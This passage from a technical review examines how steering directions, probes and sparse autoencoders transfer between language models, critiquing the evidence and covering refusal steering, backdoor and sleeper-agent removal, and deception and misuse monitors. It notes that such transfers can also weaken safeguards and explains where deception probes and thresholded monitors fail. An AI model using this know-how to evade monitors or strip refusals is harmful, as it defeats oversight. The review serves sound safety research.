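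| Happiness | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

When the map is fitted on the same concept as the direction, the transferred directions match the native ones almost everywhere. The match would be nearly as good if the models had nothing in common, so it is weak evidence for Huang and colleagues' conclusion that a linear map aligns the concepts of different models. Suppose there are just two texts, one with the concept and one without. The source model's activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target's are (7, 3) and (2, 9), which are arbitrary numbers. A matrix that sends (1, 0) to (7, 3) and (0, 1) to (2, 9) fits perfectly. The source's direction is the difference between its activations, (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). The matrix turns it into (7, 3) − (2, 9) = (5, −6), which is the target's native direction by definition.

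The same thing happens in high dimensions. An unpenalised regression can fit every text exactly if there are no more texts than entries in a source activation, here 3,584 or 4,096, and no activation is a linear combination of the others. The transferred difference of means then equals the native one, whatever the target's activations are. The results suggest that this is roughly what happened. In Llama-2-7B, the native direction for survival instinct gave a probability of 60.00%, and the two transferred ones gave 59.95% and 59.97%. For the last four concepts in the table, Huang and colleagues used the main axis of the differences between paired texts instead of their mean. An exact map then yields a weighted sum of the target's own differences, so the direction still comes from the target's activations on the concept's texts.

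A fair test requires different texts for building the steering direction and for fitting the map between models. Armstrong and colleagues used different texts for each and recovered refusal almost fully across their model pairs.

The last column of the table is therefore the informative one. Directions for coordination and survival instinct kept almost all of their effect, and those for corrigibility and myopic reward kept about 70%. Harmfulness kept 53%, happiness 42% and fear 15%. The direction for gendered terms did better than the native one. Huang and colleagues call this strong generalisation and report 17 failures in 216 cases, but in their published table 22 of the 108 transfers score worse than the model with no tool, many of them by small margins. Poor coverage is a plausible cause, because texts that define one concept differ mainly in that concept.

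They also argue that one map works for all concepts, because the matrices fitted on different concepts are far more similar to each other than to a random matrix. This is weak evidence, because the published norms imply that the random matrix has entries of about size 1. Such a matrix makes a vector roughly 60 times longer, so any fitted map would differ greatly from it.

The same problem probably affects their steering control, in which they passed the directions through a random matrix. A push that is 60 times too strong overwhelms the model, which then picks between the two answers more or less at random. This can look like successful steering. For coordination with other AIs, Llama-3.1-8B chose the relevant answer with a probability of 20% without steering, 32% under its native direction and about 50% after the random matrix. A control vector should have the same length as the real one.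 Applying the direction with both signs also helps, since reversing a real direction should reverse its effect, while a disruptive push moves the answers towards 50% with either sign.

Huang and colleagues also moved a harmfulness direction from Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-7B, which they call weak-to-strong transfer. Steering had made at most 54% of the small model's outputs harmful, but the same direction made 86% of the large model's outputs harmful (88% according to their graph), about as many as the large model's native direction. The 54% reflects how the small model responds to steering, so it is a poor measure of the direction's quality. They again derived the map from the concept's own texts.

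Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, worked on safety tasks in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. These included making models refuse harmful requests and removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave whenever they appear in the prompt. They also introduced a task called corrupted capabilities, in which fine-tuning gives a model useful knowledge tied to a backdoor, so the intervention has to remove the bad behaviour and keep the knowledge. They report success on these tasks, including when they used smaller models to align larger ones. People can also use the same correspondence to weaken a model's safeguards.

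Oozeer and colleagues' main map was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the source's activation and expands it into the target's. According to Bello and colleagues, they trained it on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps (a matrix plus an offset). The compression limits how freely the autoencoder can fit its training texts compared with an unpenalised regression, but it is still unclear whether the map transfers anything beyond those texts. In a post on the project, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues report a transfer rate of 96% between models of the same family fine-tuned on identical backdoor data. Both models learned the behaviour from the same examples, so a close correspondence is less surprising than it would be for a concept that each model had learned on its own.

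Oozeer and colleagues got poor results with affine maps, although most other groups found such maps sufficient. The tasks, texts and fitting methods all differed, so it is hard to say which was responsible. Armstrong and colleagues later compared linear and non-linear maps on the same text and found little difference in recovery, which suggests that Oozeer and colleagues' affine maps did poorly for some reason other than their inability to capture non-linear relationships.

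The same group also fitted autoencoder maps between a base model and its fine-tuned version, and used them to turn the fine-tuned behaviour on and off while the model runs. This transfer is easier because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights.

### Maps fitted without the concept

Bello and colleagues fitted their maps on general text, which avoids the circularity. They used ten million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. For the instruction-tuned models, they used a mixture that was one third chat. The maps went from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model to a 9-billion-parameter one, and each took about 200 minutes to fit on a single computing node. They wanted to test the hypothesis that an affine map connects the representations of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data.

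For refusal, they built a direction from 128 ordinary and 128 harmful instructions in each model and found that the transferred direction had the same effect as the native one. But they judged only 15 answers at each strength. If the true rate is around 50%, a rate measured on 15 answers has a standard error of 13 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 18 points. The transferred direction could therefore have had only two thirds of the native effect, and a comparison at any single strength would not have shown the difference.

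They also steered the larger model on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as narcissism and openness. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other under the native direction and under the transferred one. The correlation between the two measurements averaged 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the trait. But a transferred direction that has no effect could produce an equally high correlation. Suppose the unsteered model's preferences range from −5 to 5 across questions, and the native direction adds 1 to each. If the transferred direction changes nothing, the two sets of preferences still correlate perfectly.

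The average squared difference between the two sets of preferences is more informative, and would be 1 in that example. Bello and colleagues report values between 0.005 and 0.1. These are reassuring only if the native direction moved the preferences by much more than about 0.3, the square root of 0.1. A better measure would correlate the changes each direction causes from the model's unsteered preferences.

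In a smaller demonstration, the researchers mapped the sparse features of the 2-billion-parameter model directly to the larger model's activations. The resulting directions made the larger model write in capitals, mention dogs or continue in French. They worked better than directions mapped through the smaller model's activations.

Lee and colleagues fitted their map from the models' output heads, without running any text. The output head has one vector u for each token, so the vectors of two models with the same tokenizer can be paired by token. They sampled 100,000 tokens, fitted a least-squares matrix A from the source's vectors to the target's, and applied A to steering directions at whichever layer they wanted to steer. This is plausible because a vector added to the residual stream at an early layer is still part of the sum at the end, where it raises the scores of tokens whose vectors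 point the same way.

Applying A to a steering direction is only right if A is close to a rotation. Token vectors act like probes because they score activations. If each target token vector is A·u, a displacement that changes all the scores by the same amounts in both models must be mapped by the transpose of A⁻¹, which equals A when A is a rotation. This is the reverse of the rule for probe weights. Most of the models in question do differ by approximately a rotation. Lee and colleagues computed the cosines between 20,000 token vectors in each model and found that they correlated strongly between most models of the same family, but not in Gemma-2.

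They steered Llama-3-8B with directions from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions to test seven behaviours, most of which are in the table above. In most cases, varying the steering strength changed the answers in much the same way as it did with the native direction. They also subtracted transferred toxicity directions in GPT-2 on 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text, and toxicity usually fell about as much as it did with native directions.

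The method also lets one check a transferred direction with little computation before steering, by listing the tokens whose output vectors are nearest to it. For a myopia direction transferred from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter model, the list included "simpler" and "immediate". A list of unrelated tokens would be a warning that the transfer may have failed, although some useful directions in early layers may not correspond to any words.

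*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* removes the need for a shared tokenizer. It describes each model's activations by their relation to a common set of anchors and projects directions into those shared coordinates. This method has a similar weakness if the coordinates are dot products with the anchors' activations. Matching those dot products transfers a steering direction by the rule for probe weights, which works only to the extent that the models differ by a rotation.

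The work on Gemma-2 and Llama-3 supports fairly firmly that, within one family and up to 9 billion parameters, a direction can keep much of its effect even when the map was fitted without the concept's texts. Neither group compared its transferred directions with random ones of the same length, but this probably doesn't matter much, at least for refusal, because random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect in Armstrong and colleagues' later tests. Bello and colleagues' map between activations worked in Gemma-2, the family where Lee and colleagues found low similarity between token vectors, so dissimilar token vectors don't rule out transfer. The early evidence for transfer between families was thinner. It came mainly from the last column of Huang and colleagues' table, where the effect ranged from nearly nothing to more than the native direction's.

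### Larger targets and specialised sources

Later work moved to much larger targets. *VERS* (2026) concerns Qwen3 models that reason at length before they answer. It trains a pair of networks on the 1.7-billion-parameter version, one of which turns an activation into a written explanation while the other rebuilds the activation from it. Training them is expensive, which is a good reason to reuse the results elsewhere. *VERS* moves a steering direction to larger models with a ridge map, brings it to length 1 and tunes the strength for each model. The direction reduced both the length of the reasoning and the number of paragraphs expressing doubt at every size tested, up to a model with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. (*PRISM* also carries directions to much larger models.)

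The two networks transferred less well. Through linear maps, they could explain and rebuild activations from models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, but the rebuilt activations kept only 33% to 39% of the original variance, compared with 63% in the small model. The explanations also contained little that was specific to the larger model. Transferring a steering direction requires much less of the map, which only has to be accurate along that direction.

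A source model can also be useful because it has learned something that the target hasn't. *ExpertSteer* (2025) notes that a model's own steering vectors are limited by what that model has learned, and takes vectors from specialised expert models instead. It uses autoencoders to bring the two models' activations to the same width, pairs the two models' layers by mutual information (a measure of how much one set of activations reveals about the other), and extracts the vector from the expert.

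A single vector probably cannot carry expertise in the ordinary sense. The same few thousand numbers go into the target model whatever the question is, so they are unlikely to contain the facts of medicine or law, but they can change which of its existing abilities the model uses. *The Master Key Hypothesis*, which transfers capabilities by aligning linear subspaces, is consistent with this. Its intervention raised a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of a 14-billion-parameter model further trained for the purpose. In the paper's analysis, success depended on what the target had learned in pretraining, and the intervention made the model more likely to follow lines of reasoning it could already produce.

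## Transferring a probe to monitor another model

A probe scores the target model's activations without changing them, so a transfer succeeds if the scores are right. In the experiments so far, transferred probes have usually ranked texts nearly as well as native probes. But a monitor has to flag some texts and not others, which takes more than a good ranking, and few of these experiments measured how often a transferred probe misclassifies texts.

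### The rule for probe weights

Suppose the source model has a probe with weights w, and someone wants to use it on texts that only the target model reads. The probe expects a source activation, so the useful map is the reverse one, which predicts the source's activations from the target's:

h_source ≈ N·h_target + c.

Putting this prediction into the probe gives

w·h_source ≈ w·(N·h_target + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_target + w·c,

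where Nᵀ is the transpose of N, the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The target's probe therefore has the weights Nᵀw, and its constant grows by w·c.

In the earlier example, the target's activations were the source's multiplied by diag(2, 0.5), so N is diag(0.5, 2) and the transferred probe has weights (0.5, 2), as before. Moving the source's probe (1, 1) like a steering direction would instead give it weights (2, 0.5). It would then score the target activations (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) at 4 and 0.25, although the source's probe scores both of their counterparts at 1.

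Fitting N as a separate regression works better than inverting the forward matrix M. The inverse doesn't exist when the models have different widths, and when the widths match, noise makes it unreliable. For example, if a coordinate has variance 1 in both models and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the best prediction of either from the other multiplies by 0.1, but inverting the forward prediction would multiply by 10. A probe transferred with this inverse would put its largest weights on the coordinates the two models share least.

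Transferring a linear probe doesn't require fitting the whole matrix N, because Nᵀw is identical to the weights of a ridge regression, with the same penalty, that predicts the source probe's score directly from the target's activations. The transfer therefore amounts to training a new probe in the target to reproduce the old one's scores on unlabelled text. The source probe could also be non-linear, because the regression needs only its scores. The transfer can be checked without labels by measuring how well the new probe's scores match the old one's on held-out text. This check is more direct than the coverage score, which depends on how the fitting text varies in the source, whereas the reverse regression shrinks directions along which the text hardly varies in the target.

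### Probes kept more than steering directions did

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used all six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, for a total of 12 cases. For each pair they fitted a ridge map in each direction on 12,800 neutral texts (6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each once in full and once cut to its first half). The probes were Fisher discriminants with a penalty, and the steering directions were differences of means. To keep a direction from appearing more effective just because it was applied more strongly, they compared steering effects at strengths that changed the target model's predictions on neutral sentences by a fixed amount.

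The table gives the percentage of the native tool's performance that the transferred tool kept, first for truthfulness and then for sentiment. For probes, performance is AUROC minus 0.5, so a negative percentage means the transferred probe did worse than guessing.

| Source → target | Probe, probe rule | Probe, steering rule | Steering direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81 / 89 | 62 / 84 | 64 / 93 |
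| Llama → Gemma | 89 / 86 | 10 / −10 | 44 / 72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 83 / 91 | 74 / 86 | 54 / 65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88 / 91 | 10 / 17 | 53 / 70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 91 / 91 | 83 / 86 | 62 / 70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89 / 91 | 87 / 85 | 69 / 81 |

The probe kept more of its native performance than the steering direction did in every case except sentiment from Llama to Qwen. Transferring a probe by the steering rule lowered its performance by 2 to 19 points when the target was Llama or Qwen, and removed nearly all of it when the target was Gemma. This may be because the steering rule tends to produce a vector that behaves like the target's difference of means. Gemma's own difference of means steers the model but hardly works as a probe, with an AUROC of about 0.6 for either concept. The opposite mistake was just as damaging. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred Gemma's steering directions by the probe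 rule, the directions had between −13% and 7% of the native effect.

A Procrustes map, for which the two rules are the same, worked about as well as the ridge maps for transferring probes in ten cases. It did worse for sentiment probes transferred to Gemma, which kept 57% and 76%.

Most of these results are inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. A tool that kept at least 80% would count as strongly shared between the models, and one that kept less than 50% as weakly shared. Both tools were strongly shared in two sentiment transfers to Qwen. In the truthfulness transfer from Llama to Gemma, the probe was strongly shared and the steering direction was weakly shared. The other nine cases fit no category, mostly because steering fell between 50% and 80%. Sadeghi and Becker call the advantage of probes a tendency in three models, and the 12 cases are far from independent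 because each model takes part in eight of them.

They add other caveats, the most important of which concerns the AUROC scale. The native probes have AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, so close to the maximum that a probe can become much worse at separating the classes while its AUROC barely falls. d′, the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations, has no ceiling. By that measure, the transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of the native probes' separation, which was still more than the steering directions kept in nine cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts much worse than neutral ones, with an R² of 0.13 to 0.47 against 0.48 to 0.70, so poor mapping may explain part of the steering loss. That seems likely, given how much Armstrong and colleagues gained by adding task prompts to the fitting text.

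A transferred direction can also work without resembling the native one. In the two cases where a sentiment direction was transferred into Gemma, its cosines with the native steering direction were −0.17 and −0.02, yet it had about 70% of the native effect. A low cosine is therefore not a reason to discard a transferred direction before testing it.

The most practically useful result is for the "unknown" probe, which needs new labels for every model. The three models agree only moderately on which questions they can't answer (Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Even so, transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC, or 82% to 92% on the d′ scale. Transferred steering directions for the same concept kept 30% to 79% of their effect on questions where the model had been guessing.

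### Anchor texts instead of a map

Connecting ten models in pairs would take 90 maps. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han avoid this by giving all models a common set of coordinates. They run 300 fixed prompts, the anchors, through each model. For any other text, coordinate i is the cosine between its activation and the activation for anchor i, after subtracting the anchors' mean μ from both:

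uᵢ = cos(h − μ, aᵢ − μ).

Every text then has 300 coordinates in every model, regardless of the model's width. A probe trained on these coordinates in one model can run directly on another model's coordinates. Adding a new model takes only 300 forward passes.

The method doesn't require fitting a matrix, but anchor coordinates agree only between models that differ by a rotation and an overall change of scale. Suppose the mean is zero, two anchors lie along the two axes, and a text has the activation (0.6, 0.8). Its coordinates are 0.6 and 0.8, and rotating the whole model doesn't change them. Stretching the model by diag(2, 0.5) moves the text to (1.2, 0.4) while the anchors still point along the axes, so the coordinates become 0.95 and 0.32. A fitted map could undo this stretch.

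Kim and Han tested five instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. For each of ten concepts, including harmful requests, sycophancy and sentiment, they trained a probe on four of the models and tested it on the fifth, using each model once as the target. The average AUROC was 0.95 for the first four targets and 0.74 for Gemma. Very few anchors were enough; with Mistral as the target, the AUROC was 0.952 with 75 anchors and 0.959 with 600.

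The 0.95 slightly overstates how well the method works, because for four of the concepts the positive and negative examples come from different datasets. The toxicity probe, for instance, scores 1.00 at separating toxic comments from news articles, but a probe for news style might do the same. Where both classes come from the same dataset, the scores are more uneven, at 0.95 for harmful requests, 0.88 for sentiment and 0.77 for anger versus joy. When Kim and Han tested the harmful-request probe on a different dataset, JailbreakBench, its score fell to 0.81, partly because some harmless prompts there sound harmful. They report no scores for native probes alongside these figures, so it is unclear how much of each shortfall is due to the transfer and how much to the difficulty of the task.

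They also chose each model's layer by comparing labelled directions across models, which uses labels from the target model. This made little difference, since fixing the layer at five eighths of the depth in every model worked just as well. The choice of anchors may matter more. Eighty of the 300 anchors come from collections of harmful or alarming prompts, so the set includes many prompts like those the harmful-request probe is meant to detect. Using 300 trivia questions instead might give a worse result.

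Gemma's concept directions differ from those of the other models, which fits its weak result. In anchor coordinates, directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.79 among the other four models but only 0.19 between those models and Gemma. However, Sadeghi and Becker used ridge maps to move probes into a newer Gemma model with little loss. Even Gemma-2 worked well as a source. A probe trained only on its coordinates averaged 0.92 in Mistral.

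To steer a model, Kim and Han turn anchor coordinates back into an activation by adding up the target's anchor activations, each centred, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by its coordinate. In matrix form, this multiplies the source's direction by YᵀX, where the rows of X and Y are the centred and scaled anchor activations of the source and target, respectively. Ridge regression would also multiply by (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, which corrects for the anchors varying more in some directions than in others. Without that correction, the method can distort a direction even when the source and target are the same model. For example, if XᵀX is diag(9, 1), the direction (1, 1) becomes (9, 1), which is 39 degrees off.

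That may be why steering kept less than detection did. In Mistral, Kim and Han compared the behaviour at strength −5 with the behaviour at +5:

| Change from −5 to +5 | Transferred | Native | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, original dataset | 22 points | 31 points | 3 points |
| Refusal rate, JailbreakBench | 43 points | 44 points | 7 points |
| Refusal rate, XSTest | 46 points | 55 points | 2 points |
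| Sentiment score (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The refusal results are good, but any output that a safety classifier labels safe counts as a refusal, even a helpful answer that is harmless. Neither the transferred nor the native direction had a consistent effect on gender bias, racial bias or mathematics.

### A threshold and a false-alarm rate

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks texts across all thresholds, but a monitor runs at a single threshold, usually a strict one because most of the texts it checks are harmless. A monitor's usefulness therefore depends on how many harmful texts it catches at a false alarm rate that the people handling the alarms can tolerate.

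A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch only a small share of harmful texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow normal distributions with equal variance, the distance between their means, in standard deviations, is d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The share of harmful texts caught at that false-alarm rate is then Φ(d′ − 2.33).

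| AUROC | Above-chance AUROC, relative to 0.97 | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 100% | 63% |
| 0.95 | 96% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 85% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 13% |

A transfer that lowers a probe's AUROC from 0.97 to 0.90 keeps 85% of its above-chance AUROC, but at a 1% false positive rate the probe catches fewer than half as many harmful texts. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, the native probe would flag 63 of them and the transferred probe would flag 30, each along with 999 harmless requests. These figures assume normally distributed scores. Real scores aren't exactly normal, and they are most likely to depart from normal at strict thresholds, so one should measure the detection rate rather than calculate it from the AUROC.

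The source probe's threshold doesn't carry over either. The term w·c adds the same constant to every score, so omitting it leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes a monitor's threshold wrong. Even with w·c included, the old threshold is wrong because a regression's predictions vary less than the scores it was fitted to. Suppose the source probe's scores on harmless prompts have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the transferred probe explains half of the variance, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.71. The old threshold then flags only about 0.05% of harmless prompts, which looks like an improvement, but the monitor also misses far more of the harmful ones.

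Resetting the threshold for the target model is easy and requires no harmful examples. It involves running harmless prompts through the target, scoring them with the transferred probe and setting the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. This takes many prompts, because with 1,000 only the top ten determine the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate could easily lie anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000, the range narrows to 0.8–1.2%. The prompts also have to resemble the inputs the monitor will score.

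In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. He then copied the probes, without any map, to two models further trained from each base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on XSTest, the dataset used for training, and by at most 0.053 on an independent set. But at their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts written to sound harmful in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models.

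Changing the data can hurt a probe's performance even more than changing the model. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but in the same base models it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the independent set. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) finds a similar weakness in lie detectors. In Qwen models, detectors trained on one dataset and applied to another flag more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. Neither result involves mapping between models, so a transferred probe will have these problems as well as those caused by the mapping.

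### Probes for misuse and deception

Very little published work transfers probes for misuse or deception between separately trained models. Most studies build and test their probes in the same model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which detects harmful content in Llama-3.1-8B, lists transfer to other models as unvalidated. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.90 for most of its deception and sabotage probes in the largest Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models. This shows that good source probes exist but leaves open whether they would work in other models.

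The evidence for misuse is encouraging but limited. Along with Kim and Han's harmful-request probe, it includes Lee and Kondor's probe for privacy violations, which transferred well from Qwen to Mistral. Neither result includes a false-alarm rate.

A useful baseline for a transferred misuse probe is a classifier that uses only the prompt's text, since it works for every model without transfer. Tsatsos trained one on short sequences of characters. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, the base models' probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On the independent set, their advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and at the low end there is little reason to read activations.

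Copying a probe to another model without mapping between their representations can fail even when the models are closely related. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) applied probes from chat models to the corresponding base models, and the AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.717 in Mistral and from 1.000 to 0.700 in Llama. The probes may rely on something that chat training added and the base models lack.

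Tsatsos recounts an early negative result on deception from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction that detected the trigger transferred between sleeper agents with different goals if they shared a base model, but not between sleeper agents built on different base models. One would expect this failure without a map from one model's representations to the other's.

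The main positive result comes from *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a small single-author study of three models from different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Nyoma asked each model about 24 facts, once plainly and once with an instruction to play a role that required a false answer. *Rift* represents activations by their cosine similarities with those from 48 neutral anchor prompts, then trains a probe to detect lies in one model and applies it to the others. The AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 across the six ordered pairs of models and averaged 0.933. The average was 0.821 when the test lies came from a bluffing game instead of the role-play, so that both the model and the type of prompt were new.

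The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the plain questions, so the probe might have been detecting length. Nyoma checked this by padding the plain questions with filler. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer in the pairs with Phi-3 collapsed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe scored almost every honest answer above almost every lie. Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the filler, so this could be an artefact of the padding, and Nyoma leaves the question open. For now, the evidence that a deception probe can transfer between model families rests mainly on two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters each, both instructed to lie.

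Those instructions are a problem for deception probes in general. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) separates cases in which a model lied successfully from cases in which it gave the correct answer despite a prompt telling it to deceive. Both kinds of case got the same scores, so the probe was detecting the deceptive prompt rather than the lie. A monitor is supposed to catch a model that deceives without any such prompt. Even if a perfect map transferred this kind of probe to the target model, the transferred probe would be no better at that task than the original.

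Improving the probe before moving it is therefore worthwhile. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that the directions a deception probe in Llama-3.1-8B weights most heavily seem to encode surface features of its training data. Restricting the probe to a few well-chosen principal components let it detect deception in new datasets almost as well as probes trained on those datasets. Finding these components without labels from the new data is harder. Having a language model pick them from examples closed 78% of the gap on one dataset and 25% on another. The study used a single model, and nobody seems to have tested whether a probe restricted this way also transfers better between models.

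Some monitoring tasks don't require moving the probe, because the source model can read the target's output. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this for hallucinations, meaning claims that a given context doesn't support. An observer model reads the context and another model's answer, and a probe on the observer's activations scores the answer. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 across four observers, and the smallest observer, with 3 billion parameters, did almost as well as the largest. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728.

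This works for answers from any model, but each answer requires an extra pass through the observer, and the threshold still has to be chosen carefully. At the default threshold, the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations it detects with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.763 overall. It fell to about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in only around 10% of their answers. Because the observer receives only the text, it also can't replace a probe meant to find information that the target model represents internally but doesn't write down.

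## Transferring a sparse autoencoder and its labelled features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) contains thousands of probes and as many steering directions, so moving one to another model requires the conversion rules for both. The transfer is worth attempting because the labels describing what each feature responds to could be reused. If the features still mean the same thing in the new model, it could get a labelled dictionary with little extra work.

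### What an SAE computes and why it is costly

The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths:

f = σ(E·h + e).

Each row of E is a probe for one feature, and σ sets most of the scores to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest scores, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps those above a learned threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features:

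ĥ = D·f + g = g + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ,

where dᵢ is column i of D. If a feature for chess has strength 5, the decoder adds 5 times the chess direction. Training adjusts all four sets of weights to bring ĥ close to h while few features are active.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used 4 billion tokens to train an SAE for one layer of a model with only 160 million parameters. The features must then be labelled. Usually another language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a description, which then needs testing. *SharedSAE* gives the example of Gemma Scope, a public collection with separate SAEs for different Gemma 2 models and layers, and millions of features to describe.

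### Moving the encoder and the decoder

Suppose a small source model has an SAE and a larger target model has none. Chen and colleagues convert a target activation to the source's coordinates with the reverse map N (offset c), run the SAE there, and convert the result back with the forward map M (offset b). Because both maps are linear apart from their offsets, these steps collapse into a new SAE for the target:

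f = σ((E·N)·h + (E·c + e)),

ĥ = (M·D)·f + (M·g + b).

The encoder's rows follow the rule for probe weights and the decoder's columns follow the rule for steering directions.

For this to work, the two maps should undo each other. Even if the SAE rebuilt every source activation perfectly, the target would get back M·(N·h + c) + b, which may differ from the original h. Chen and colleagues therefore train both maps together and penalise this round-trip error as heavily as the prediction error.

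Suppose a coordinate has variance 1 in both models and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Separate regressions would each multiply it by 0.9, so the round trip would shrink it to 0.81 of its original size. With this penalty, both factors rise to about 0.98 and the round trip keeps 0.96. But if the correlation is only 0.1, the penalty raises the factors from 0.1 to about 0.75. The maps then pass on a coordinate that the two models hardly share, which improves the round trip but gives the source model's encoder misleading input.

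### How well the transferred SAEs worked

Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models: Pythia with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models in each pair shared a family and a tokenizer. They fitted the maps on web text, leaving out special tokens. For a fixed layer in the smaller model, they chose the layer in the larger model whose activations correlated best with that layer's activations.

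The next table shows how well the SAEs performed without further training. Added loss is the rise in the model's next-token prediction loss when the rebuilt activation replaces the real one. The round trip sends the larger model's activations through both maps but not through the SAE.

| Measure | Pythia | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance, SAE in its own model | 17% | 11% | 21% |
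| Unexplained variance, transferred SAE | 52% | 39% | 42% |
| Added loss, SAE in its own model | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Added loss, round trip only | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Added loss, transferred SAE | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

These SAEs beat random ones but are a poor substitute for an SAE trained on the target. Chen and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that the transferred weights can only read and write within a subspace as wide as the smaller model. That can't be the main problem in GPT-2, because the round trip passes through the same narrow space and adds only 0.04 to the loss. The SAE adds only 0.08 in its own model, yet together they add 0.96.

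A more likely reason is that the converted activations differ from the small model's own. The round-trip penalty favors maps that encode the larger model's information in the smaller model's coordinates, including those that normally hold something else, and the SAE was never trained on such input. In Gemma-2, by contrast, the separate losses of 0.30 and 0.50 add up to 0.80, close to the combined loss of 0.85.

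### A cheaper start for training

A transferred SAE can also serve as the starting point for training a new one. In the Pythia pair, SAEs that started this way explained about 90% of the variance after 30% to 50% less computation than SAEs that started from random weights. The maps themselves cost little, at 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for a full training run. Features also turned less during training than features with a random start did, so many were already close to their final directions. (Nobody checked whether their labels still fitted afterwards.)

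The saving applies only if the small model's SAE already exists. Training it takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than the 6 × 10¹⁶ saved by halving the larger run, so it isn't worth training a small SAE just to speed up a large one. The estimates also exclude the compute used to run the language models and collect activations, which fitting the maps requires from both models.

The advantage of a transferred start probably shrinks in longer runs. Chen and colleagues fitted curves in which the error falls as a power of the computation used. The exponent was 0.14 from a transferred start and 0.16 from a random one in Pythia, and 0.10 against 0.15 in GPT-2, so the gap slowly narrows. For small dictionaries, the computation spent on the maps can cancel the saving. They didn't repeat this experiment in Gemma-2, and it is unknown whether transfer saves as much computation in models of the size people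 deploy.

### Which features survive

To find out what kinds of feature transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the grammar but changing the topic. A sentence about buying apples, bananas and pears might become one about fostering cats, dogs and fish. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version (such as a feature for the last comma in a list) and semantic if it was active on only some (such as a feature for food).

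They then compared each feature's contribution to the score of the actual next token before and after transfer. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. This may be partly because structural features are active more often, so preserving them reduces the map's average error more. The division between structural and semantic features is rough, because a feature that responds to the word "but" counts as structural if every rewrite keeps the word. Still, the result is a reason for caution in safety work, where the features of interest are often semantic and rare.

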